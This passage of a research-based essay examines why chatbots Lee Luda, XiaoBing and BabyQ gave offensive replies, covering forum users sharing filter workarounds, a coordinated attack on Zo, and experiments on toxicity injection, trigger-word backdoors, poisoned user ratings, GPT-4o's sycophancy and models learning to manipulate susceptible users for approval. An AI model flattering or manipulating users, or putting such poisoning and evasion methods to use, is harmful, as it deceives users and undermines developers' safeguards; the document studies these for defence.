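Microsoft may have relied partly on the Chinese internet already being censored. When asked in 2016 why XiaoBing had fared better than Tay, Microsoft engineer Lili Cheng told The Register that Twitter had many trolls, whereas the Chinese government controlled the internet and even censored particular words. Such censorship might keep slogans out of a database of forum posts, but it would be less effective against irony. The remark about the China dream contains no word that a censor would look for.

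### Whether the QQ version worked the same way

Nobody has shown that the XiaoBing in QQ groups matched this description. Zhou and colleagues list QQ among more than 40 platforms but do not describe that version separately. They write that Microsoft designed different personas for different platforms and regions, but they describe only the WeChat persona in detail. Tencent may also have added its own filters.

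The paper cites a newspaper article from September 2019, so this version of it was finished at least two years after XiaoBing was removed, and "nowadays" in the sentence about the 70% refers to that later period. The share could have been lower in 2017. Microsoft's module for checking whether a stored pair suited the persona came out in July 2018, so XiaoBing must have had a different or cruder filter when it was on QQ.

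The paper's history of the system helps explain the remark about the China dream. XiaoBing's fourth generation, which Microsoft launched in August 2016, still relied on retrieval for general conversation. Generative models arrived with the fifth generation in August 2017, the month XiaoBing left QQ, and the screenshot was circulating by the first days of that month. XiaoBing therefore probably retrieved the remark rather than composing it, which would mean that the sentence was already in Microsoft's databases. It could have come from a forum or from a conversation with an earlier user. Microsoft could have looked up the sentence, but it has not said in any known statement that it did.

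It is therefore well documented that XiaoBing learned after its release, but that learning is only a possible cause of the reply that apparently led Tencent to remove the bot. To establish whether it was the cause, one would need the stored pair and the date Microsoft added it.

### What Turing Robot disclosed about BabyQ

Turing Robot's press release and its remarks to Liu about sensitive words describe BabyQ's purpose and what it should have refused to discuss. They don't reveal what text BabyQ drew on, whether it selected or composed its replies, or whether the company kept BabyQ's conversations.

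The test version on the company's website also answered "No", but the company did not explain how that version was connected to the one on QQ, so its answer does not show whether QQ users taught BabyQ to say this. If the website ran a separate copy that had never talked to QQ users, they cannot have taught it that answer. But Turing Robot may well have run both from the same servers, in which case anything BabyQ had learned on QQ would also have appeared on the website.

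According to Zhou and colleagues in Microsoft's paper, XiaoBing's technology also powered other companies' characters from 2015, and these included Tencent's chatbots. They don't name BabyQ or date the arrangement with Tencent. Their account makes Zhang's Huanqiu article more credible in counting the BabyQ of September 2018 among the characters that ran on Microsoft's technology. If BabyQ already ran on it in 2017, the account of XiaoBing's databases would apply to BabyQ too. But it would then be odd for Turing Robot to host a test version on its own website and to answer for the bot's sensitive words. Turing Robot's technology remains the better guess for 2017, and there is no comparable description of it.

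The table below marks a route as documented if a developer, a regulator or the press has said the bot used it, whether or not it produced any of the offending replies. The marks for XiaoBing refer to Microsoft's system as a whole, not specifically to the QQ version.

| Route | Lee Luda | XiaoBing | BabyQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documented: 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages | Documented: online conversations and the bot's own chats | Unknown |
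| Response database | Documented: 100 million sentences by women in their twenties | Documented: online conversations, lectures, news quotations and the bot's own chats | Plausible: the definition of patriotism reads like a copied joke |
| Learning after release | Unknown, but unlikely: the company described retraining as a plan | Documented: Microsoft collected the bot's chats from May 2014 | Unknown |
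| Steering | Documented: users led it into sexual talk | Plausible: the ranking model takes account of earlier messages | Plausible: the screenshots may leave out earlier messages |

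## What collected conversations show about the abuse of Lee Luda

Luda's users probably could not change what the bot told other users, but they chose what to ask it and which of its answers to publish. Their posts show that Luda sent hateful replies about minorities and that some users sent Luda sexual abuse. The press often conflated these two problems. The Korea Herald, for example, introduced one article by describing the bot as "subjected to sexual harassment and taught hate speech", which makes it sound as if the harassers caused the hateful replies.

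### The hateful replies

Luda's most famous reply was about lesbians. According to Choi, in *"Looks Like Lesbian Genitalia"… 'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, an Asia Economy article of 9 January, the user had asked, "Why are you sensitive about lesbians? Why do you dislike them?" Luda answered that it really hated this, which seemed low-class and gave it goosebumps. (The headline's first phrase is evidently a mistranslation of "low-class".) Other outlets very likely translated the same reply with "disgusting" and "creepy", since the ideas come in the same order. The user's question assumed that Luda disliked lesbians, but most English reports present the reply as an answer to a plain request for an opinion. In DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021), the word "lesbian" alone triggers it.

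The user assumed the dislike and asked for reasons, so a stored sentence that gave reasons for disliking something would have scored well. To that extent the user steered the bot. But "sensitive" suggests that Luda had already reacted badly to something, and the published exchange doesn't include that earlier reaction. The user may have goaded the bot into reacting that way, or may have been startled by a slur and asked what it meant.

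The other replies are reported with even less context. Asked about transgender people, Luda wrote "Yuck, I really hate them" and added a crying emoticon, according to VICE. TNW's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that it also used a racial slur for Black people. Lee, writing in The Korea Times, says the bot called disabled people "wrong" and the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport "disgusting". An agency report in South China Morning Post, *South Korean firm takes down LGBT hating chatbot*, quotes Luda as saying it would "rather die" than live with a disability.

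Like the reply about lesbians, "Yuck, I really hate them" could originally have been a complaint about something else. The remark about preferring death to disability is harder to explain that way, because it reads like a view someone had expressed about disability. The response database therefore probably contained some real prejudice too.

Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, told Lee that the developers should have run enough simulations and beta tests before the launch. They did run a beta test, in which 1,500 people talked to a trial version from June 2020, according to *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot ‘Iruda’ Case and Its Implications* (Choi and Hong, 2021), a study from ETRI, a Korean electronics research institute. The test had only one participant for every 500 people who later used the bot.

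### How the sexual abuse spread

On 30 December 2020, a week after the launch, a post that treated Luda as a sexual object appeared on Arca.live, a Korean forum site. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes the site as male-dominated and treats this post as the start of the controversy. Users there and on DC Inside, a larger site similar to Reddit, posted screenshots of sexual conversations as proof of what they had got the bot to say. Some wrote guides for others to follow.

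Luda's filter blocked a list of sexual words, so users looked for indirect wording it would miss and asked one another for instructions on the forums. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said on 8 January that the company had fully expected such behaviour and kept adding missed keywords while the service ran. Users still had a reason to keep searching, because each new keyword blocked one workaround and hundreds of people could learn about another from a single post.

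Only six of the articles that Choi and Hong analysed date from before 8 January, while 340 appeared from 8 to 12 January. The early abuse therefore spread mainly through the forums rather than the news media. Once the press reported it, newcomers, many of them trolls, arrived in large numbers at the Lee Luda gallery, DC Inside's board for Luda.

The argument over hateful replies grew in the same days. On 9 January Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the web portal Daum, shared the screenshot about lesbians and called for the service to stop. A day later, Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* described a growing online movement to suspend it. By 11 January, according to Buaeri's *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*, people were hotly debating the discriminatory replies on social networks and forums.

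This order suggests that coverage of the harassment led more people to test Luda on other sensitive subjects. Some of them would have been critics looking for evidence against the company, and Lee Jae-woong used his screenshot as such evidence. But these dates show when replies became news, and a reply that a user received in December might not have drawn attention until January.

### Why users thought they had trained it

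The press repeated the users' claim that they had "trained" Luda. The article on Daum describes users sharing ways to "educate" the bot. One report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, states that a "personalization element allowed users to train the chatbot", and that they trained it to attack women, sexual minorities, foreigners and disabled people.

Some of Luda's features adapted to the individual user. Choi and Hong write that it could imitate a user's way of talking, and Oh writes that it remembered details from earlier conversations. It also tracked an intimacy level, which normally rose or fell with the closeness shown in the chat. One user in the gallery posted a "tip" for raising it.

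Someone who talked to Luda about sex every evening may therefore have found it more willing by the end of the week. This would go beyond steering in the strict sense, because the effect could outlast one conversation. But one user's higher intimacy level would not change Luda's answers to other users. No published account explains how much the level affected Luda's choice of reply.

Luda's compliance also has a simpler explanation. Its stored sentences came from an app for people in romantic relationships, so many were probably affectionate or flirtatious. Oh argues that this is why Luda could respond to sexual requests at all. If couples had already supplied sexual talk, the bot didn't have to learn it from the men on Arca.live.

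### Conversations from the Lee Luda gallery

The most systematic evidence of what users did comes from *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected posts made in the Lee Luda gallery between 1 and 8 January 2021. They chose this period because it ended as the trolls began to arrive. Each post had a screenshot of a conversation and a title written by the poster. The researchers kept 639 dialogues after discarding suspected fakes, unreadable images and screenshots that showed only one side of the exchange.

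Three researchers then labelled every dialogue by the type of conversation, judged from the screenshot alone, and by the user's purpose, judged from the screenshot and the title. They revised their guidelines over four rounds, then relabelled the whole collection.

To measure agreement they used Fleiss' kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by luck:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here P is the share of pairs of labels that match, and Pe is the share expected to match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.648 for conversation type and 0.604 for purpose. Annotators who labelled at random, in the proportions of the final results, would have matched on about 20% of the types and 30% of the purposes. By that estimate, two researchers agreed about 72% of the time on both questions.

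Most of the conversations were friendly or unremarkable. The researchers classed 178 as chats between friends, 89 as romantic, 55 as ice-breaking and 167 as "other". Another 89 contained sexual perversion or harassment, and 61 contained hate speech or controversial social issues. These last two groups made up 23.5% of the collection, so abuse was already common in the gallery before the newcomers arrived in January.

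The labels depend mainly on what the user wrote, so the figure of 61 is not a count of hateful replies from Luda. The purpose called "hate speech or harassment" covers users who sent insults or slurs to see how the bot would react. The guidelines exclude attempts to manipulate Luda into hate speech, and they place attempts to draw out its opinions on controversial matters under "societal issues". In one dialogue of that second kind, a user ordered Luda to stop being a feminist and the bot cheerfully agreed. Luda's reply looks like a conviction only when read without the order.

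Cho and colleagues' main finding is that the content of a dialogue may not reveal the user's purpose. Two men could have equally tender conversations with Luda, one because he enjoyed them and the other to see whether persistence would get the bot to agree to a relationship. The second man's purpose would be clear only from the title he gave his conversation.

In some dialogues, Luda raised the controversial content first, although the user had shown no intention of testing it, and the user then told the gallery how astonished he was. These dialogues are the best evidence that people could receive offensive replies without seeking them. Cho and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were, and a screenshot could still omit an earlier provocation. But they worked from whole posts rather than a newspaper's selection, and they found such cases before the press drew attention to Luda's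 prejudices.

*Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a companion study of the same 639 dialogues, examined how sincerely people treated the bot. In 345 dialogues, users disclosed nothing personal. They expressed positive thoughts or feelings in 150 and negative ones in 81. In the other 63, they gave only facts such as a location.

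To judge sincerity, the researchers compared the user's tone in the chat with the title. They called a user "double-faced" if he was warm towards Luda but mocked it in front of the gallery. They found 104 such cases, and 49 in which the user was warm in both places. In another 62 the user was surprised by the bot's answer, and 342 had too little information to judge. Agreement on "double-faced" was only 0.452, the lowest for any label in the study, so the two-to-one ratio is rough. It still suggests that many of the affectionate conversations were performances for other forum members.

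### RICoTA and the difficulty of judging purpose

In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned these dialogues into a test for language models. They dropped 30 dialogues on which the original annotators had not agreed and kept 609. They gave each title and conversation to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and asked it to choose among the six purposes.

| User's purpose | Cho and colleagues, 639 dialogues | Choi and colleagues, 609 dialogues | GPT-4's F1 score |
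|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 314 (49.1%) | 300 (49.3%) | 0.385 |
| Technical test | 114 (17.8%) | 109 (17.9%) | 0.363 |
| Societal issues | 72 (11.3%) | 70 (11.5%) | 0.496 |
| Dating simulation or taming | 64 (10.0%) | 59 (9.7%) | 0.520 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 54 (8.5%) | 51 (8.4%) | 0.202 |
| Private information | 21 (3.3%) | 20 (3.3%) | 0.312 |

The researchers use "taming" to mean attempts to make Luda's replies fit the user's own wishes, which were often sexual. In a technical test, a user might check whether the bot remembered an earlier message or could handle a typo. Users who asked for private information had correctly guessed that the replies might be based on real people's details.

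GPT-4's overall F1 score for purpose was 0.380, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive calls that are correct with the share of the true cases it finds. Its accuracy was 38.1%, lower than the 49.3% it would have reached by answering "no test" for every dialogue. It tended to label dialogues as tests when the researchers had judged them to be ordinary conversation.

Part of this failure came from the instructions. The annotators had worked from long guidelines, while GPT-4 received one line for each category. The line for "hate speech or harassment", the category with the lowest score, described only sexual desires and sexual harassment. Later models with fuller instructions might do much better. Even so, the result should concern any company that hopes to block abusive users by guessing their intentions, because a filter that raised this many false alarms would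 interrupt many harmless chats.

Choi and colleagues labelled almost half of the dialogues they collected as involving no test of any kind, and many of the technical tests as idle curiosity. These labels don't support their broad description of the collection as dialogues "capturing jailbreak attempts", by which they mean attempts to manipulate a chatbot past its restrictions.

### Why a fan forum cannot give a rate

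None of these percentages can be applied to Luda's 750,000 users. The researchers counted dialogues rather than people, and one anonymous user may have posted many of them. Even if 639 different people had posted, they would have been fewer than one user in a thousand. Lee reports that over 80% of Luda's users were teenagers, but nobody knows the ages of the people in the gallery.

A larger problem is that users choose which conversations to post. If 1% of all conversations with Luda were hostile and users were 30 times as likely to post a hostile conversation as a friendly one, hostile conversations would make up about 23% of the posts. The share would also be about 23% if half of all conversations were hostile but shame made users only 0.3 times as likely to post them as friendly ones. The gallery's actual figure of 23.5% is compatible with either situation.

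Cho and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their companion study, along with the short period and the small community. Their rules for discarding posts add another bias. They left out every post with more than one screenshot to keep the items independent, but a long attempt at taming or a guide for others would often need several. They also discarded screenshots that appeared more than twice, which was sensible for building categories but removed traces of the copying by which the abuse spread.

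### A comparison with Microsoft's Zo

Calculating a rate of abuse requires the operator's records, which Microsoft had for Zo, an English-language chatbot it built on XiaoBing's technology and ran from 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete conversations of 2,000 of Zo's roughly one million users. They chose 500 users from each of four messaging services and balanced the sample across periods and levels of activity.

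At least three judges read each user's full record and chose a main motive. Ordinary conversation was the largest group, at 31.2%. Another 16.1% were trolling, which meant trying to trick Zo into saying something embarrassing, and 10.1% mainly wanted sexual or romantic talk. The share who wanted to abuse the bot verbally is uncertain, because the study gives 10.1% in its table and 4% in its text. The seven groups add up to about 100% only with the lower figure.

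These percentages exclude the 26% of the sample who tried Zo briefly and lost interest. With them included, trolls made up about 12% of the sample. That figure can't be applied to all of Zo's users, because a sample balanced in this way over-represents smaller platforms and rarer habits. It would be even less reliable for Luda, which had different users and a different persona.

The comparison is more useful for showing how hard it is to judge motives. Brinkman and Grudin's judges could read everything a user had sent, yet the first three agreed on only 20% of the users, and 30% of the decisions took six or seven judges. The three researchers had a harder task, because they worked from one screenshot and a title.

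Zo also had users who behaved much like Luda's tamers. They tried to break the bot down over many sessions and told it that it needed training, although it retained almost nothing from one exchange to the next. Other people argued with Zo, saw it contradict itself and were pleased to think they had changed its mind. Their belief was not evidence that they had influenced it, and the same caution applies to people who boasted of training Luda.

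### Whom people blamed

Journalists and commentators differed on who or what was to blame in the Luda case. DW wrote that users had "effectively hijacked" the bot, while TNW traced its hate speech to the training data. VICE reported that many users blamed the company itself. Lee Jae-woong agreed, and Choi's first article quotes him as saying that the company should not shift responsibility onto its software or data. Jeon also held the company fundamentally responsible, though he wanted schools to teach pupils about the misuse of technology as well.

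For a wider view of the coverage, Choi and Hong collected 963 articles published between June 2020 and 9 February 2021 on the news pages of Naver, South Korea's leading web portal. After removing duplicates, very short items and news round-ups, they analysed the remaining 849 with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. They assigned each article to its most probable topic and named the 16 topics themselves.

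Between 8 and 12 January, 61 articles were mainly about sexual harassment, 81 about discrimination and hate, 86 about the suspension, and 112 about the collection or leaking of private messages. After those five days, sexual harassment of the bot was no longer a separate topic, and privacy became the main subject. The six topics that Choi and Hong connect with privacy contain 398 articles, or 47% of the total, including 140 on the disposal of Luda's model and database.

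A topic model identifies what an article is about but not whom it blames, so an article about discrimination could accuse the users, the company or Korean society. Choi and Hong themselves attribute the hateful replies to the data Luda had learned from and the company's failure to filter them, and the sexual abuse to users of certain forums. They also found 27 articles mainly about a dispute that had little to do with the bot. After criticism of the men who had abused Luda, some people demanded punishment for the writers of sexual fan fiction about male pop stars.

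In *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, a study from Sungkyunkwan University, Kim and Kim (2021) examined readers' comments as well as news coverage. They found that the public's worries about data were mostly about how the company had collected it and what it contained. These worries concern the company and its data rather than the people who talked to Luda, although Kim and Kim also describe the sexual harassers as "manipulative users". The finding covers only worries about data, so it doesn't establish that data worried the public more than hate speech did.

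Oh's 2025 conference paper emphasizes gender. Based on a close reading of Scatter Lab's public statements and ethics checklist, it considers three candidates for blame: the developers, the users, and a Korean internet that tolerates the sexual exploitation of women. Oh doubts that users taught Luda its hateful replies, because the replies appeared too soon after the launch. This timing is weak evidence, since a bot that updated quickly could change within hours. The company's account of how Luda worked better supports Oh's conclusion.

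Nobody outside the company has seen the data, and couples' messages are unlikely to be full of hatred of homosexuality, so Oh also hesitates to blame the developers for the data. But even a small number of hateful sentences can surface often once users raise the subject.

Oh does criticize Scatter Lab for making the bot a young woman. The company's chief product officer said that most of the development team were women, who thought they would be better at creating a female character, and that the main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh finds this explanation inadequate and notes that the company's founders and most of its engineers were men. Lee Jae-woong made a similar criticism in 2021, saying that a woman of the bot's age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in Korea. The argument helps explain the sexual abuse, but it explains less about the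 slurs against Black or disabled people, because a male character reproducing the same prejudices could also have sent them.

### Coordination, imitation or separate attempts

Brinkman and Grudin describe a coordinated attack on Microsoft's chatbot Zo. Over six days, more than 900 people organised through the forums 4chan and 8chan sent it almost 200,000 messages. Microsoft's staff noticed the attack because the word "Tay" suddenly became common in the conversations. They had also joined the forums, where they could read the attackers' plans, including a post listing the tricks the company had already detected.

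No comparable coordinated attack on Luda has come to light. The AI Incident Database report refers to groups of users training the bot to obey sexual commands, and the guides on Arca.live show that people helped one another, but sharing a method is different from agreeing to attack a target together. Most of these users seem to have wanted a compliant Luda for themselves, or a screenshot to show off. The sexual abuse is best described as imitation, since one person found a way round the filter and others copied it.

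The hateful replies seem to have come from many separate conversations. Some users asked leading questions, some were testing the bot's opinions, and others were surprised by its replies. Imitation probably increased after 8 January, when anyone who had read the news could ask Luda the same question. People would also have insulted it without any encouragement. Brinkman and Grudin cite a 2015 study that found profanity in 80% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, compared with 15% of conversations between people.

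Scatter Lab's logs could show how much of the abuse came from an organised campaign, from users imitating each other, and from people acting separately. An organised campaign would appear as a burst of similar messages from many accounts within hours. Imitation would appear as a slower rise after a particular forum post, and separate attempts as differently worded messages spread across the 20 days. No such analysis has been published.

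## What experiments show about chatbots that learn from their users

Researchers have retrained other chatbots on deliberately corrupted conversations or ratings to study what abuse like that aimed at Luda would do to a bot that learned from it. Even a full record of the abuse of Luda could not show this. The researchers need a copy of the chatbot that was not trained on the corrupted data for comparison, because public chatbots in *Why So Toxic?* (2022) gave toxic replies to some harmless questions without any retraining.

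### Retraining on abusive conversations

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied bots that a developer periodically retrains on their recent conversations. The developer trains the bot to imitate what users wrote and leaves out the bot's own replies because they might reinforce its mistakes. A hostile user's insult can therefore become an example that the bot learns to imitate.

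The researchers tested two generative chatbots, both tiny by today's standards. They built the first, DD-BART, by training a model with 140 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 13,118 everyday dialogues from websites for learners of English. The second was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with about 400 million parameters, which its developers had trained on dialogues chosen for qualities such as empathy. Other chatbots played the users. For each bot, the researchers generated 24,000 conversations of ten messages, and a hostile program took part in a set share of them. They retrained the bot on a random half of the conversations, and did this five times.

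They then gave each retrained bot 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic pieces of conversation to answer. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, counted the toxic replies. These are the results when the hostile program fitted its abuse to the conversation:

| Conversations containing abuse | DD-BART, harmless input | DD-BART, toxic input | BlenderBot, harmless input | BlenderBot, toxic input |
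|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% | 42.9% |

A small amount of abuse mainly taught the bots to answer abuse with abuse. With abuse in 1% of conversations, DD-BART insulted abusive users in about one reply in ten, but polite users in only about one in 800. Getting it to insult polite users frequently took abuse in between 10% and 30% of conversations.

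The abuse also had to fit the conversation. When the hostile program sent randomly chosen insulting tweets, even a 30% dose led DD-BART to give toxic replies to only 1.5% of harmless messages, compared with 22% when the abuse fit the conversation. A crowd pasting in slogans might therefore do less lasting damage to such a bot than a smaller group having nasty but coherent conversations with it.

Weeks and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a form of data poisoning that ties the bad behaviour to a particular word. At a 10% dose, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of harmless messages containing the word but to only 1.3% of those without it. A developer who tried a few ordinary questions would probably notice nothing wrong. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6.5% of messages containing the word. The rate was higher when the abuse used to poison it was more repetitive, but repetition would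 also make the abuse easier to spot.

The true rates of toxic replies were probably higher, since the classifier missed about a third of toxic comments in its own test. But the users were simulated, and the study counted conversations rather than people, so a company can't use it to work out how many hostile accounts would be dangerous or whether banning them would help. The researchers present Tay as a real attack of this kind, but their experiment shows only that such an attack could work, not that it happened to Tay.

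### What filters achieved

Weeks and colleagues tried several defences at the 30% dose, first against plain abuse and then against abuse that the attacker had reworded to get past a filter. The table gives the share of toxic replies to toxic input.

| Defence | DD-BART, plain | DD-BART, reworded | BlenderBot, plain | BlenderBot, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 40.1% | 33.8% |
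| Researchers' filter on the training data | 5.9% | 36.7% | 2.2% | 15.8% |
| Perspective filter on the training data | 10.9% | 31.0% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Researchers' filter on the training data and the bot's replies | 5.4% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Labelling training replies as toxic or clean | 6.6% | 33.5% | 2.1% | 16.4% |

Perspective, a widely used moderation service, caught only 17.3% of the abuse at its recommended setting, so the researchers used a stricter one. The last defence keeps the toxic examples but labels them, and the developer then asks the bot for clean replies.

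The results for plain abuse overstate how well the researchers' own filter works, because it was trained on similar language. A filter trained only on insults caught 70% of the toxic material in DD-BART's data instead of 97%. Checking replies as well as training data helped most against reworded abuse, but much of it still got through.

Filters also block harmless speech. *Hate Speech Detection in Chatbot Data Using KoELECTRA* (Shin, Chin and colleagues, 2021) used 351,432 replies that users had taught the Korean chatbot SimSimi, each judged by at least ten people. A classifier trained on most of the replies scored an F1 of 0.66 on the rest. It rated "I'm gay" as moderately offensive, although the human judges had found almost nothing wrong with it. Because the classifier received only the reply and not the message it answered, it could also miss replies that merely agree with a toxic message.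 *Optimus* (2025), a later study of toxicity in retrained chatbots, treats such replies as a separate class.

### Telling trolls from helpers

A developer can also judge the people who supply the data. In the Meta study *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues trained a safety classifier rather than a chatbot. Simulated users supplied the training data, which were real sentences labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Each training set had only 200 sentences, about ten per user.

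When every user was an honest helper, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, it rose to 31% (guessing would give 50%). The defences checked for labels that differed from the predictions of a model trained on the other data.

| Defence | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 29% |
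| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Blend users' labels with the model's predictions | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Judge each example partly by its user's record | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove every wrong label, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing the worst users and then the suspicious examples from everyone else worked best against ordinary trolls. Removing users alone worked less well because it also discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave.

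Every defence failed against "gaslight" trolls, who supplied only subtly unsafe sentences and marked them all as safe. Most of the defences made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the data contained no correctly labelled sentences of this kind to expose the false labels. Some of the subtle sentences, like several of Luda's most notorious replies, contained no swear words and were offensive only because of their meaning.

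The researchers also examined messages from the public to BlenderBot 3, a later Meta chatbot. Crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, as rude or inappropriate. A dose of 10% is therefore plausible, although one rude message is less than a thoroughly abusive conversation. In a sample of 527 messages, considering each user's other messages again helped to identify trolls. Ju and colleagues did not test repeated rounds of learning, in which errors might accumulate or correct themselves.

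### When users supply ratings

Current language models also learn from users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. Training makes well-rated replies more likely. Learning from ratings looks safer than imitating users' messages, because users can only rate what the model has written.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that ratings of a model's replies can change what it presents as fact. They trained small open models, mainly one with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of which were poisoned to favour false claims about invented things. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Each question had only two options, so at 51% the model had lost its preference for the truth and was choosing at about chance.

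The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers asked open questions about the same things. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the model gave the false claim in only 16% of its answers. After the usual 200 poisoned ratings, however, 60% of the model's solutions to open programming tasks contained a security flaw that the ratings had favoured. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact.

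With false financial news, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. One hundred poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the honest ratings concern other subjects and don't cancel them out. If this holds for larger systems, a big user base offers less protection than one would expect. Weeks and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because they kept the amount of training data fixed.

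The training method matters too. With a second method, Hillel and colleagues report a figure of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. They call this comparable to their main result, which overstates the similarity. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which also used the second method, models learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned examples, but the preference only partly carried over to new questions. Those poisoned examples came from a dataset that a developer had adopted, not from users.

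None of these experiments shows that the public could do the same to a commercial model, whose safeguards outsiders can't inspect. Some newer designs also limit how far one user's influence spreads. The system in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) adapts to a user's messages during a session but starts each session afresh, so a hostile user could spoil only their own session. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes that chatbots learn selectively from logged conversations, because a user's comment may justify a change only in certain situations, or no change at all.

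### A fault that needed no trolls

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither explanation involves hostile users.

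User approval also helped the faulty model pass testing. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. This account is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the user ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

Other evidence makes the explanation plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, tended to give favorable ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. These ratings covered whole conversations and did not show how the same users would have rated a better reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case of a user praising a model for a reply that broke its restrictions.

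In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them for approval. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

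### Training a bot to withstand pressure

Developers can also add examples to teach a bot to resist steering. *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (2023) shows that messages can lead a bot to a toxic reply over several turns even when each sentence passes a check on its own.

The Korean company TUNiB tested a remedy. Jang, Kim and Park (2022), in *A New Dataset for Ethical Dialogue Generation in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had pairs of writers compose 4,452 dialogues in which one played a hostile user and the other a chatbot that answered well. The hostile user might spread an offensive request over several innocent-looking messages, appeal to the bot's sympathy, or simply keep asking. The dialogues covered sexual harassment and hatred based on race or region, gender, and age. (The printed counts for the four subjects add up to only 3,022, but they match the total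 exactly if the 158 given for race and region should be 1,588.)

The researchers trained a generative Korean chatbot with 1.3 billion parameters on these dialogues. Two workers then tried the same 100 attack patterns, of up to six turns each, on the bot with and without the extra training. They counted a defence as successful if the bot said nothing unethical, directly or indirectly. Successful defences rose by an average of 42%. This probably means 42 percentage points, because the original bot had hardly defended itself at all, so a relative increase of 42% would be trivial.

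The workers who made the attacks also judged the replies, and the test used the same four subjects as the training. The improved bot still gave some unnatural answers, repeated unfamiliar offensive expressions, and sometimes gave in when pressed repeatedly. It could not handle kinds of hatred that were missing from its training examples. Jang and colleagues suggest combining the training with a classifier.

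### Which results could apply to the three bots

Experiments on retraining can explain a bot's replies only if its developer had retrained it. If the chief executive's account is right, Scatter Lab had not retrained Luda by January 2021, so poisoned conversations and ratings cannot explain what it said that month. The experiments are relevant to his plan to use the hostile messages as training material. If Scatter Lab had let users decide which messages were acceptable, it would have faced trolls like those in Ju and colleagues' study. Having its own staff label the messages would have avoided that problem, though staff could still have misjudged subtle sentences.

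TUNiB's experiment is more relevant to what happened to Luda because it concerns steering. But TUNiB's bot could compose a refusal, while Luda could only select from stored sentences. Similar training might have taught Luda to rank a refusal higher, if its database contained a suitable one.

XiaoBing did learn from its conversations, but the percentages from Weeks and colleagues don't apply to it because they are for generative models, in which each example has a small effect. XiaoBing probably retrieved its remark about the China dream from a database, where one stored sentence can be enough to produce such a reply. If that sentence was a user's joke, a toxicity filter would not have flagged it, and the user's record might not have looked like a troll's.

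For BabyQ, whose design is undocumented, the experiments offer only possibilities.

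## What the companies changed and how far it was checked

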